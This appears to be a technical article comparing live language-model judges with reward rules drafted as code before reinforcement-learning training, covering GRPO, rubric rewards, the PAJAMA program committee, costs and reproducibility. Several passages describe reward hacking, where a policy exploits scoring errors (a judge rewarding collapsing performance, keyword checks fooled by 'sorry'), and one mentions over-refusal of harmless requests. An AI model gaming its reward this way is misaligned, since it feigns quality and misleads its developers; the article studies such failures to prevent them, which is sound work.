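# Reinforcement Learning with Reward Rules Drafted in Advance by a Language Model

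## Replacing a live judge with reward rules written in advance

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model can write fluently and follow instructions. For open-ended tasks, the scores often come from a second language model, a live judge, which grades every answer during training. Alternatively, developers can ask a language model (the drafter) to write the scoring rules as program code before training starts, then use that code unchanged throughout training instead of a judge.

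Reward rules written as code take little compute to run and always give the same answer the same score. But if a rule wrongly rewards some turn of phrase, it does so every time, and reinforcement learning is very good at finding whatever earns a reward.

### How a score changes a model

Researchers call the model in training the policy. Training starts from a prompt, such as a maths problem or a customer's complaint. The policy writes several complete answers, choosing words with some randomness so that the answers differ. Each answer is called a rollout. If the model works in steps, such as searching the web before it replies, the whole sequence counts as one rollout. A scoring function gives each rollout a number, called the reward. An update then adjusts the policy's internal weights to make the wording of higher-scoring answers more probable and that of lower-scoring ones less probable.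 The process repeats with the updated policy and the next batch of prompts.

Verma (2026) insists in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about such training runs, that the graded answers must come from the current policy or something very close to it. Otherwise, the calculation behind each update is no longer valid. Developers therefore can't simply grade a fixed set of answers beforehand and train on the grades, but must score new answers throughout the run. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero, each step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). Over the run's 10,400 steps, about 5.3 million answers needed a score.

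A language model picks one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the reward is typically zero until the answer ends, when the model receives a single score for the whole answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes this setup. The score gives the model little information because it doesn't show which sentence earned it.

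Nor does it mean much alone. A score of 0.7 could be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one, so the update needs a baseline for comparison. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the score, and that network is often about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper option, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, in which the baseline is the average reward of several answers to the same question. The resulting quantity is the advantage:

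Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, m is the mean reward of its group and s is the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. In Verma's group of four answers to one maths question, two are right and two are wrong, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
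| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

The update makes answers like 1 and 4 more likely and answers like 2 and 3 less likely. If all four had scored 1, or all four 0, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group. Only score differences within the group affect learning, so a rule that gives all four answers the same half point has no effect, but a rule that scores two equally good answers differently does.

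Dividing by s is optional, and there is a decent case against it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers score alike. In a group of 16 answers, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1 if eight are correct, but a single correct answer gets about 3.9. Without the division, the two figures are 0.5 and 0.94. Their variant of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but does not divide by s.

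Two mechanisms usually keep each update small. One limits how far a token's probability can be pushed, typically to about 20% from its value when the policy wrote the answer. The other is a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started with. Liu and colleagues drop the penalty. They argue that it exists to keep the policy near the sort of text on which a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based checker's accuracy doesn't depend on staying near such text. That seems right for a program that compares a final number with the known answer, but it is less convincing for rules that a drafter wrote with certain typical answers in mind, because the policy can move towards answers the drafter did not foresee.

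### Three ways to score an answer

Training has no direct access to what the model's owner really wants. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) treats every practical score as a proxy for a true reward that is out of reach, so choosing between a live judge and rules written in advance means choosing between proxies.

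A live judge is the most flexible of these methods. The training system sends it the question, the policy's answer, a description of what counts as good and perhaps a correct answer, then turns its reply into a number. In the simplest version, the judge rates the answer from 1 to 10. Ackermann and colleagues explain that a live judge is worth using despite the trouble because many tasks, such as mathematical proofs, have too many valid answers for a fixed check to recognise. Learned reward models, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers, are similar in that a neural network must also process every rollout. A policy can exploit either kind of reward. In one of Ackermann's runs, a small judge was given the correct answer but still gave rising scores to a policy whose true performance was collapsing.

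The judge can also work from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria in ordinary language. The terminology is confusing because a team can write the entire rubric before training and still need the judge to apply it to every answer.

Before training, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models use reference answers to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of roughly 20,000 medical prompts and as many scientific ones. Each criterion had a label, and one version of the method turned the labels into weights: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. During training, the policy wrote 16 answers per prompt, and another model, gpt-4o-mini, judged each one. In the weighted version, it judged every criterion separately, and the reward was the weight of the criteria the answer met divided by the total weight. An answer that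 met an essential and an optional criterion but missed an important one would score 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. This version requires between 112 and 320 separate judgments per prompt.

On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the best rubric-based version beat a judge without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. In that version, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single overall rating. A fixed weighted sum of the criteria did less well, and so did one generic list of criteria for all prompts. Both results are discouraging for replacing the judge with frozen code, which has to fix its formula beforehand and will often have to serve many prompts.

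OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards still use a live judge. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke the desired handling of unsafe requests into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether the response contains a short apology or criticises the user. During training, a grader model received the answer with an instruction to reply only yes or no, and the probability it gave to "yes" became an input to the reward. A simple formula weighted 18 to 23 inputs, depending on the kind of response the request called for, and added the total to the score from an ordinary reward model. The researchers also tested graders of four sizes on answers they had labelled by hand. Average accuracy was 44% for the smallest grader and 94% for the largest, so even with the propositions fixed in advance, their effect in practice depended heavily on the model that applied them.

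*Autorubric* (2026), a framework for this kind of grading, states in a footnote that rubric rewards are interpretable but not deterministically verifiable in the way a programmatic check is.

Frozen code is the option that removes the judge. An ordinary rubric adds up points over a list of criteria, and a judge model decides whether the answer meets each one. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) also adds up points over criteria, but a language model translates each criterion once into a Python function, which then awards the points. The code can also express logic that a flat checklist cannot. For instance, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the program can reward other antibiotics and penalise an answer that recommends amoxicillin without a warning. Dhole and colleagues used their functions to compare finished answers and did not train a policy on them. They warn that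 a policy might learn to trigger the checks without meeting the criteria they are meant to test.

| Way of scoring | Fixed before training | What assesses each rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Live judge | A general instruction to the judge | A language model |
| Rubric with a live judge | The criteria, and sometimes their weights | A language model, guided by the criteria |
| Frozen code | The whole procedure | A deterministic program |

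### Draft, freeze, train

In the drafting stage, the owner describes the task and what a good answer looks like, and the drafter turns this into functions that take an answer and return a score. In the freezing stage, the team stores one version of the code and does not change it during a training run. The training stage uses the same loop as above, except that a function call replaces the judge. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes how common it has become for models, which used to be the ones tested, to write the unit tests, answer keys and reward functions that define a correct answer for other models.

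The practice of fixing reward rules and then training on them came from mathematics and programming, where checking an answer has long been easier than producing one. R1-Zero learned from two hand-designed rules of equal weight. An accuracy rule compared the final answer with the known one, or ran submitted code against test cases, and a format rule checked that the model had put its reasoning between the right tags. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. *DeepSeek-R1* says the team avoided learned reward models on such tasks because they had seen these models lead to reward hacking in large runs, where the policy raises its reward by exploiting errors in the scoring while real quality stalls or falls. Retraining the reward models would also have required a lot of computing and complicated the work.

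When the same team trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, it went back to learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness because it had no rule that captured them. It used these models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, after finding that training on their rewards for longer could lead to reward hacking.

The practice of having a language model draft reward rules came from robotics. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write reward code for a simulated four-legged robot and a robot hand. They contrasted this with earlier work that asked a language model for reward values throughout training, which took many queries. Their system used the code for planning, not to train a policy. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) came closer to the present method in *Text2Reward*, where GPT-4 wrote the reward code and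 a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained a robot policy on it. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, this worked about as well as using expert-written code, or better. A month later, in *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had the model revise its code between training runs.

These robot results only partly transfer to text. A simulator gives the reward code clean variables, such as the position of a cube or the angle of a joint, so Xie and colleagues note that their code does not need to do any perception. Code that scores a written answer gets a string of characters and must determine from it whether, for example, the writer has apologised.

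### How the rules can be wrong

A specification error is any difference between what the rules reward and what their owner wants. It may be a bug in the code. For example, one function that a model wrote for Dhole and colleagues declared a maximum of 20 points, but its parts added up to only 19. The error may also lie in the author's intention, even if the code implements it exactly.

Chen and colleagues describe two overlapping sets, the answers that should be accepted and the answers that the written check accepts. A false rejection is an answer that meets the real requirements but gets no reward under the rules, as when a maths checker marks "1/2" wrong because the key has "0.5". A false acceptance is an answer that earns the reward but fails the real requirements, such as a program that passes every test but breaks on an input the tests left out.

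Many false acceptances come from a missing requirement, something the owner wants and no rule checks. R1-Zero supplies an example. Its two rules covered correctness and format, and the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, to which neither rule attached any penalty. For R1 the team added a reward for the share of words in the target language, and accepted a slight loss of performance in return. (Chen and colleagues use "omission" for a good answer that the check leaves out. That is a false rejection, the opposite of what a missing requirement produces.)

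A small task will serve to follow the method from draft to finished run. A customer writes to a shop because a parcel is late, and the policy has to write the reply. The shop has five wishes:

- The reply stays under 120 words.
- It quotes the order number.
- It apologises.
- It promises no delivery date.
- It says nothing untrue.

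## Cost, speed and reproducibility compared with a live judge

The shop could skip the rules and have a live judge check each reply against its five wishes. The cost would depend mostly on how many replies the policy writes during training and how much text the judge must read for each.

### What a judge costs

A judge's bill grows with every answer:

judge cost = steps × prompts per step × rollouts per prompt × price per judgement

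With frozen rules, most of the bill arrives before training:

rules cost = drafting and testing + (answers × cost of running the code)

Running a short program costs so little that the last term hardly matters. The cost of the judge also grows with the number of criteria if the team sends a separate request for each one, doubles with a second judge, and recurs whenever the team repeats the run with different settings.

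*Autorubric* reports that a live judge cost about $12 for a whole training run. Saving that much would not justify even an afternoon spent writing rules. The policy, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, was trained to follow complicated instructions. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap Google model, judged its answers against an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria per prompt. Training took 50 steps, each with 32 prompts and 8 answers per prompt, so the judge scored 12,800 answers at less than a tenth of a cent each.

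The run's scores were a bigger problem than its cost. The average score on 81 held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 by step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45. Even the gain at step 25 is uncertain. When a different judge, GPT-5.4-mini, graded new answers from the original model and the step-25 model, the gain was 0.023 instead of 0.039, and a gain that small could easily be due to chance.

A live judge costs more when runs are longer or judging is harder. The table applies four prices to a run of this size and to one as long as R1-Zero's, which had 5.3 million answers.

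| Judge and task | Price per answer | 12,800 answers | 5.3 million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, as in the run above | 0.09 cents | $12 | $5,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, a separate call for each of 7.4 criteria | 0.46 cents | $59 | $25,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, long research reports | 15 cents | $1,900 | $800,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same research reports | 94 cents | $12,000 | $5 million |

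All four prices derive from *Autorubric*, but only the $12 comes from a training run. The figure for separate calls is based on a test in which Gemini 3 Flash made 819 single-criterion decisions about students' chemistry answers for $0.51. The prices for research reports are based on 65 long documents from an AI research tool. Judging all 65, on about 14 criteria each, cost $9.77 with Gemini and $61.23 with Claude. Judging the same number of answers can therefore cost $12 or $12,000, depending on their length, the number of criteria and the choice of judge.

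In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models whose list prices in April 2026 ran from $0.15 to $5.00 per million input tokens, a 33-fold range.

The break-even point is the cost of drafting and testing the rules divided by the price per judgement. If, for illustration, the rules take $2,000 of somebody's time, mostly for testing, they break even after about 2.1 million answers at the price of the $12 run. With Claude judging long reports, they break even after about 2,100. The shop's judging costs are at the low end because its replies should stay under 120 words. Even if it trained for 200 steps with the same batch size, judging all 51,200 replies would cost about $48 at the lowest price in the table. Saving money is therefore not a reason for the shop to use frozen rules, though it may have others.

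Falling prices weaken the cost argument further. Norman and colleagues list GPT-oss 120B, released in August 2025, at $0.15 per million input tokens, and GPT-4o, released 15 months earlier, at $2.50. The cheaper model judged about as well as GPT-4o on one of their three benchmarks and clearly better on the other two. A price drop of that size would cut the $5 million bill in the table to about $300,000. Paying people to test rules is unlikely to get cheaper that fast. The cost argument is strongest for teams that insist on the best judge available, because they keep switching to newer, more expensive models and miss these savings.

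Judging also takes time. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about scientific documents. Each step used 64 prompts with 32 answers each, which required 2,048 judge calls before the policy could update. They report that these calls dominate the running time, even though the judge was a fairly small open model and the calls were spread over 32 parallel workers. A larger model had written the rubrics once, before training, so the recurring work was applying them.

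### PAJAMA, a committee of programs

The saving comes with a loss of accuracy. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) measured this loss in *Codifying the Judge* using PAJAMA, a system that replaces a judge with a committee of short Python programs. The task is preference labelling, in which the judge picks the better of two answers to a question.

For each of five datasets, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 programs. Each prompt to it contained ten labelled examples and one of ten general criteria, such as relevance, readability or logical coherence. A program takes the question and one answer and returns a number. Since the programs use different scales, the researchers rescaled every program's scores to lie between 0 and 1 and looked at the difference between the two answers:

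d = score of answer 1 − score of answer 2

The program votes for answer 1 if d is greater than a threshold τ, for answer 2 if d is less than −τ, and otherwise abstains. With scores of 0.62 and 0.55, d is 0.07, so the program votes for answer 1 if τ is 0.05 and abstains if τ is 0.10. For each program, Huang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on a small labelled set, usually of 500 pairs. They then discarded programs that did worse than chance and kept the best of the rest, leaving 8 to 21 per dataset. A statistical model estimated each remaining program's reliability from its pattern of agreement with the others and weighted its vote accordingly.

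| Judge | Accuracy | Pairs judged per second |
|---|---|---|
| PAJAMA's programs | 78.1% | 439 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | 79.7% | 9.3 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 85.7% | 0.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.7% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 87.8% | 8.8 |

The programs were about 47 times as fast as the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model and nearly as accurate. They ran on an ordinary desktop processor, while OLMo ran on a dedicated graphics card. At these speeds, judging R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers in pairs would take the programs about 1.7 hours and OLMo a little over three days.

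The comparison with stronger judges is less flattering. Huang and colleagues put the programs within 8 points of GPT-5 Thinking, which they call the strongest proprietary judge, but GPT-4.1 scores two points higher in their own results. That makes the gap nearly 10 points. An open Qwen model that fits on one graphics card does just as well as GPT-4.1. Guessing would also get half the pairs right, and Norman and colleagues recommend correcting for such chance agreement with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

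κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With chance agreement at 50%, the programs score 0.56 and GPT-4.1 scores 0.75.

The averages pool all the test pairs, so the three largest datasets dominate them. Two of those datasets take their correct answers from GPT-4, which may favour a related model such as GPT-4.1. On MultiPref, which people labelled, the programs reached 72.2%, compared with 75.6% for GPT-4.1 and 68.4% for GPT-5 Thinking.

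PAJAMA can also pass a pair to a language model when the programs' votes conflict or their weighted result is close to even. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model as the fallback, accuracy reached 82.2% when the system passed on 42% of the pairs. The model alone reached 81.6% and was less than half as fast. With the stronger Qwen model, however, accuracy kept rising as the system sent it more pairs, from 84.8% at 42% to 87.7% when Qwen judged every pair. The programs therefore improved accuracy slightly with the weaker judge, but only saved time and money with the stronger one. Used as a training reward, the fallback would also bring back a live judge for a large share of the answers, along with much of the cost and variability that frozen code avoids.

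In Huang and colleagues' cost table, labelling 20,000 pairs with GPT-4 would cost $363.97 on one dataset and $296.37 on another, while drafting the programs cost $7.21 and $6.49. The programs were therefore about 50 and 46 times cheaper, roughly half the saving of two orders of magnitude (100 times) claimed in the abstract. The drafting cost is fixed, so the ratio grows with the number of pairs and would reach 100 at roughly 40,000. The ratios also depend on GPT-4's high price. At the price per judgement in the $12 run, 20,000 judgements would cost about $19, less than three times the drafting bill. None of these figures includes the cost of anyone's time.

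The researchers then trained reward models on the programs' labels for each of two datasets. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, these scored 55.8% and 61.6%, while models trained on GPT-4's labels scored 52.2% and 57.5%. The models trained on the programs' labels did worse on held-out pairs from the original datasets (92.2% against 97.2%, and 82.8% against 90.2%), though GPT-4 had also supplied the correct answers for those pairs.

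Huang and colleagues did not use the programs' scores or the reward models to train a policy with reinforcement learning. Their results therefore show how well the programs rank existing answers. Answers from a policy in training are probably harder to rank because they all come from the same model. The policy also changes in response to whatever the programs reward.

### Getting the same score twice

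People who call a reward reproducible may mean that the same answer always gets the same score, that someone can find out why it got that score, or that repeating the training run produces an equally good model. Frozen rules guarantee the same score and make the reasons for it easier to find, but they don't guarantee that a second run will produce an equally good model.

Live judges can give consistent verdicts when there is little randomness in their output. Norman and colleagues had judges assess the same pairs three to five times at temperature 0, the setting at which a model picks its most probable next token. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, where 1 means perfect agreement with themselves. Judges can be less consistent when their wording is more random. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their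 verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

The same two judges also had the worst position bias of all 21 models, meaning they tended to favour an answer because of where it appeared. Norman and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so neither position should have had an advantage, yet Qwen's verdicts split about 69 to 31 between the positions. A judge that always picked the answer on the left would have perfect test-retest reliability but would be useless. Frozen code can also be consistently wrong. If the shop's program gives full marks for an apology whenever it finds the word "sorry", it will always give them to "sorry, but this is your own fault".

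Group-relative learning can magnify small inconsistencies in a judge's scores. Suppose the policy writes four equally good replies and a judge rates three of them 0.7 and one 0.8 for no good reason. The mean is 0.725 and the standard deviation is about 0.043. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the reply rated 0.8 an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, so the update strongly favors one reply over three that are just as good. Random errors like this tend to cancel out over many prompts, but a rule's errors do not.

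Splitting the judgement into criteria reduces the random part. Bhattarai and colleagues show that if the errors on separate criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the total falls by a factor of

M = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For three criteria with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, M is 4 / 1.58, or about 2.5. Three equal weights would give 3. The formula does not account for errors that the criteria share, such as a judge's general bias toward long answers.

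A judge can also fail to return a usable score. Bhattarai and colleagues give an answer zero reward when the judge's output doesn't fit the required format, even if the answer is good. A provider may also update or retire a hosted judge, after which nobody can reproduce the old scores. A team can avoid that by keeping its own copy of an open model, or by storing reward rules as a few hundred lines of code.

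### Finding out why an answer got its score

For one of the shop's replies, a program could record that it counted 96 words, found the order number, matched "sorry" as an apology and found no date. Anyone can check that record against the reply. A live judge can also explain its verdicts. *Autorubric* requires an explanation for each verdict, but describes these explanations as after-the-fact rationalisations that can't replace human review.

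Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, built a labelling system that stores the facts behind each label. A language model first records ten facts about a request and a response, such as the topic, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the response refuses. Eight hand-written rules turn these facts into one of five verdicts, from helpful compliance down to harmful compliance, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts decides which of two responses is better. Anyone can recompute the label from the stored facts without calling the model again. Lyu and Rahmani also used a solver, a program for logical proofs, to confirm that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same facts.

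The facts given to the rules can still be wrong. If the model mistakes a history question for a request for bomb-making instructions, applying the rules correctly will still label a refusal as justified. Lyu and Rahmani state that a reproducible label is not necessarily correct. In one test, their language model returned unusable output for 8 of 200 prompts, and all eight were harmful prompts about self-harm. A failure rate that looks minor overall can therefore come entirely from the cases where mistakes matter most.

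Readable code is also easier to repair, but the effects of a repair still have to be measured. Huang and colleagues had a coding agent inspect PAJAMA's programs for superficial preferences, and it removed bonuses for numbered lists, bullet points and headings. Adding decorative formatting to one of two equally good answers changed the verdict in 23.1% of cases before the edit and 13.7% afterwards. However, the decorated answer won slightly more often after the edit, in 53.3% of cases instead of 48.9%.

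### Getting the same model twice

Even with repeatable scores, two training runs rarely produce identical models. The policy samples its answers at random, so each run learns from different text. Fixing the random seed, the number used to start the random number generator, doesn't always prevent this, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. That small difference can change a token early in an answer and alter everything after it.

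Results also depend on which model is the judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with five different judges, keeping the rubrics and rating instructions the same. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the untrained model scored 0.257 and the trained ones scored between 0.296 and 0.339. The gap between the best and worst judge was about as large as the gain from training with the worst one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the results ranged from 0.345 to 0.406. Training with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge gave nearly the best HealthBench score but the lowest GPQA Diamond score, so a team can't assume that the best judge for one subject will be the best for another.

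The science results are more reliable than the HealthBench results because they average five training runs per judge, each with a different seed. For HealthBench, Liu and colleagues estimated uncertainty by resampling the test questions, which doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. GPT-4o-mini, the judge used for the best single-judge result on HealthBench, also graded the final test, but the ranking stayed much the same when the researchers repeated the grading with an unrelated model.

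Their best HealthBench score, 0.364, came from combining two judges. The method gave more weight to the more confident judge and ignored answers on which the two strongly disagreed. Averaging two judges' ratings had not beaten using the better judge alone. The combination requires twice as many judge calls, and its lead on the science questions, 0.412 against 0.406, was not statistically significant over the five runs.

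Frozen rules take the judge out of the training loop, but training still depends on the model that drafted the rules. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o write PAJAMA's programs instead of Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on one dataset fell from 81.1% to 72.8%. A team has the advantage of choosing the drafter only once and being able to examine its rules before training, but the final model may depend on that choice as much as it would on the choice of a live judge.

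None of these studies compares frozen rules from a language model with a live judge by training the same policy on each, with everything else equal. Lyu and Rahmani come closest. They trained one model on labels from their rules and again on labels from the same language model acting as a judge. But people wrote those rules, and the training method, direct preference optimization, learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers instead of scoring new ones as the policy changes. The rule-based system also chose the pairs for the dataset, so the researchers caution against reading the result as a general comparison.

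A proper test would use the same policy, prompts and number of steps for both rewards, repeat each run with several seeds, and measure quality with a metric that neither reward had used. At the size of the *Autorubric* run, the judge would cost about $60 for five repetitions.

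## Drafting the rules with a language model

A team that wants frozen rules has to list its requirements, pick the ones that code can check, turn them into functions, weight each one and save the result. A language model can do most of this work, but the team chooses what the model sees and what it may write.

Language models have written checkers for ordinary instructions since at least 2024, when researchers at Alibaba released AutoIF. In AutoIF, a model wrote instructions, a Python function to check each one, and test cases for each function. The researchers then used the functions to select training answers.

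*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented pipeline for reinforcement learning. Before training, the researchers had a model go through 12,972 prompts and write checkers wherever a prompt contained something code could check. The model used only the prompts, without reference answers or preference labels. A live judge supplies two of the reward's three parts, so the pipeline also shows how much the researchers thought code could check.

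### Listing the requirements

A drafter that sees only the prompt is easy to apply to new prompts, but it can only pick up the wishes the user states. For example, a shop may want its replies to stay under a word limit and leave out delivery dates. A customer who asks "Where is my parcel?" won't mention either requirement, so the shop has to give the drafter a list of its requirements.

Giving the drafter extra material can help. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions about images, and gave their drafters the image, the question and the reference answer. Where they trusted the reference answer, they told the drafters to confirm that it met every essential requirement, since any requirement it failed was wrong or unnecessary. This check can catch some false rejections before training starts, though only for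 answers that resemble the reference.

In *Reward Engine*, Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026) build rules for office tasks such as writing a report from spreadsheets. Three models first list what the task requires without seeing any attempts. The models then revisit their lists after seeing a few early attempts, which show where the agent falls short and where acceptable solutions differ. Reading the attempts first would probably have made the lists depend on what those attempts contained.

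When several models draft rules, someone has to merge their lists. Yu and colleagues keep only the items that appear in most of the lists. This removes one model's odd ideas, but also any sound requirement that only one model proposed. For a team with a single task, it makes more sense to collect every proposal and have a person strike out the bad ones, because reading 20 lines takes minutes and a missing requirement can spoil the whole run. A team with thousands of prompts can't review every proposal by hand, so a majority vote is the practical choice. Neither method adds a requirement that every model missed, a limitation Feng and colleagues acknowledge in their own panel.

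### One set of rules per prompt or per task

Separate checkers for each prompt are suitable when prompts make different demands. Weng and colleagues extracted 8,887 constraints from about 5,000 instruction-following prompts, an average of 1.78 per prompt. Earlier rubric experiments by Gunjal and colleagues also support this approach, since one generic list for all prompts did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

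The drawback is that 8,887 functions are too many for a person to read. A single set of rules for a whole task can fit on one page, and a person can read that code line by line and test it on hundreds of answers.

A mistake in one prompt's checker can also distort far fewer scores than a mistake in a task-wide rule. Training ran for about 800 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt. Each prompt came up roughly twice, so a mistake in its checker would distort the scores of about 32 answers, while a mistake in a task-wide rule could distort all 410,000. In practice the difference is smaller, because Weng and colleagues told the drafter to follow a standard code pattern for each type of constraint. A flaw in the word-count pattern could affect the checkers for all 657 word limits.

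A middle option is to fix the functions and vary only their arguments. Yu and colleagues provide a small library of functions that compare text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, and boxes or points in an image. For each question, the drafter picks a function and fills in the target, such as the text "Export Volume", which is compared ignoring spaces and capitalization. A team can test a small library thoroughly, and then the drafter can only make mistakes in choosing the function or its arguments. This suits the shop well because its rules differ between customers only in the order number.

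### Deciding what code can check

Weng and colleagues restrict the drafter to 11 types of constraint: the number of words, paragraphs or sentences; text that must or must not appear; the language; the opening and the ending; list style; output format; and punctuation. Of the constraints they found in the instruction-following prompts, 31% required certain text to appear, 22% set the number of paragraphs, 18% fixed the opening and 7% were word limits.

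The drafter may write rules only for requirements that are both explicit and visible on the surface of the answer. For example, "at least 300 words" becomes a rule, but a 200-word minimum for the main body does not, because code would first have to work out where the main body begins. A request to discuss a subject also doesn't create a rule that the answer must contain the subject's name. The live judge assesses tone, factual accuracy and similar qualities.

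This strictness means the drafter leaves out more requirements, but the rules cause fewer false rejections. The tradeoff is sensible when a judge scores the omitted requirements, which otherwise go unscored.

A language model with no list of permitted rule types will try to write rules for almost anything. In *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent considered up to five ways of scoring a type of task and implemented the best one. It wrote 118 scripts, including rules named `Contradiction_Detection`, `Politeness_Constraint`, `No_Unsupported_Claims` and `Scientific_Claims_Match`. A simple rule cannot detect contradictions in general, but it might search for "not" near a repeated phrase, or for a number that differs from the reference answer. Such a check could still be useful, but anyone who reads only the names will think the reward covers more than it does.

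Of the 118 scripts, 112 were executable. The test called each function once on a made-up example and checked that it returned a number, so a function that returned 1 for every answer would have passed.

The scripts also did little of the scoring. RLAR chooses a scoring tool for each prompt, and 96.4% of the calls during training went to reward models based on language models. Results in maths and programming still dropped when the researchers removed the agent's code. With the full mix of tools, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score across the test suite rose from 29.1 to 47.2, compared with 45.9 when GPT-5 judged every answer.

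Yu and colleagues have a more precise test for what belongs in code. The function should check a value in the answer, never a judgement about the answer. Suppose the answer must correctly describe a man in a red hat to the left of a bicycle. A drafter could make this look verifiable by having a model reply "true" or "false" and having code compare that reply with "true". The comparison would be deterministic, but the model would still be making the judgement. To prevent this, they give the drafter only the functions that suit the task, such as text comparison for reading signs and labels.

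### From a sentence to a function

In Weng and colleagues' method, the drafter creates a record for each constraint it finds, with two fields for the type and the original wording. One record might contain the type `keyword_count` and the wording "mention Kimi at least 3 times". A second model call then turns each record into a Python function that takes the prompt and the answer and returns true or false.

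The second call receives the records but not the original prompt, so hostile instructions in the prompt are less likely to end up in a program that will run thousands of times on the training machines. A person can also use the records to check how the drafter interpreted the prompt without reading any code.

Writing code directly from the requirements would be simpler and would allow conditions that no fixed type covers, such as the rule about penicillin allergies that Dhole and colleagues describe. That freedom is probably worth having for one task with one careful reader, but it would be hard to control across thousands of prompts.

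When a constraint is vaguely worded, the drafter is instructed to write the weakest check that is still faithful to the wording. For example, where the constraint asks for numbered steps, a sample function in the instructions accepts any answer in which at least one line begins with a number and a full stop.

Each function must then run once without an error. If it fails, the drafter gets up to three more attempts before the pipeline drops the check. A successful run shows that the code works without crashing, but testing whether it measures the right thing requires real answers with known labels.

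Teams also have to decide what happens when a check breaks during training. Weng and colleagues retry the check and count the constraint as violated if it still crashes or times out, so the policy may lose reward because of a fault in the scoring code. In Reward Engine, a check can return no judgement, and a stored receipt records whether the check found a violation, lacked evidence or failed to run. Group-relative learning needs a number for every answer it uses, so a team that allows "no judgement" has to decide how to handle answers without a score. Leaving such an answer out of its group is probably fairer than giving it a zero.

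### Letting a model read the answer first

Free text is hard for code to interpret, so some systems have a language model pull out the relevant facts and leave the rest to fixed rules. Yu and colleagues do this for requirements with a checkable value. The model finds the value in the answer, and a function compares it with the target. The model does not see the target, because it might copy that instead of reading the answer.

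Removing the comparison function barely changed accuracy on 1,000 ordinary answers (95.0% with it, 95.3% without). But among answers written to expose weaknesses, removing it raised the false acceptance rate from 11.5% to 15.1% for those that discussed the problem but never gave a result.

As a training reward, the full system beat ordinary answer checking by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data. The researchers used those same benchmarks to pick each run's best checkpoint, which inflates both methods' scores.

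Lyu and Rahmani take the same idea further with their ten stored facts, six about the request and four about the response. One rule gives the verdict "justified refusal" when the topic is sensitive, the user asks for a specific method and the response is a refusal. If no rule fits the facts, the system abstains.

The language model reads each request once, and every response to that request shares the resulting facts. This seems to reduce refusals of harmless requests. In an exploratory comparison of five pairs of training runs, models trained on labels with shared facts refused harmless requests 2.99 percentage points less often than models trained on labels for which the language model reread the request with each response. The researchers detected no difference in refusals of toxic requests.

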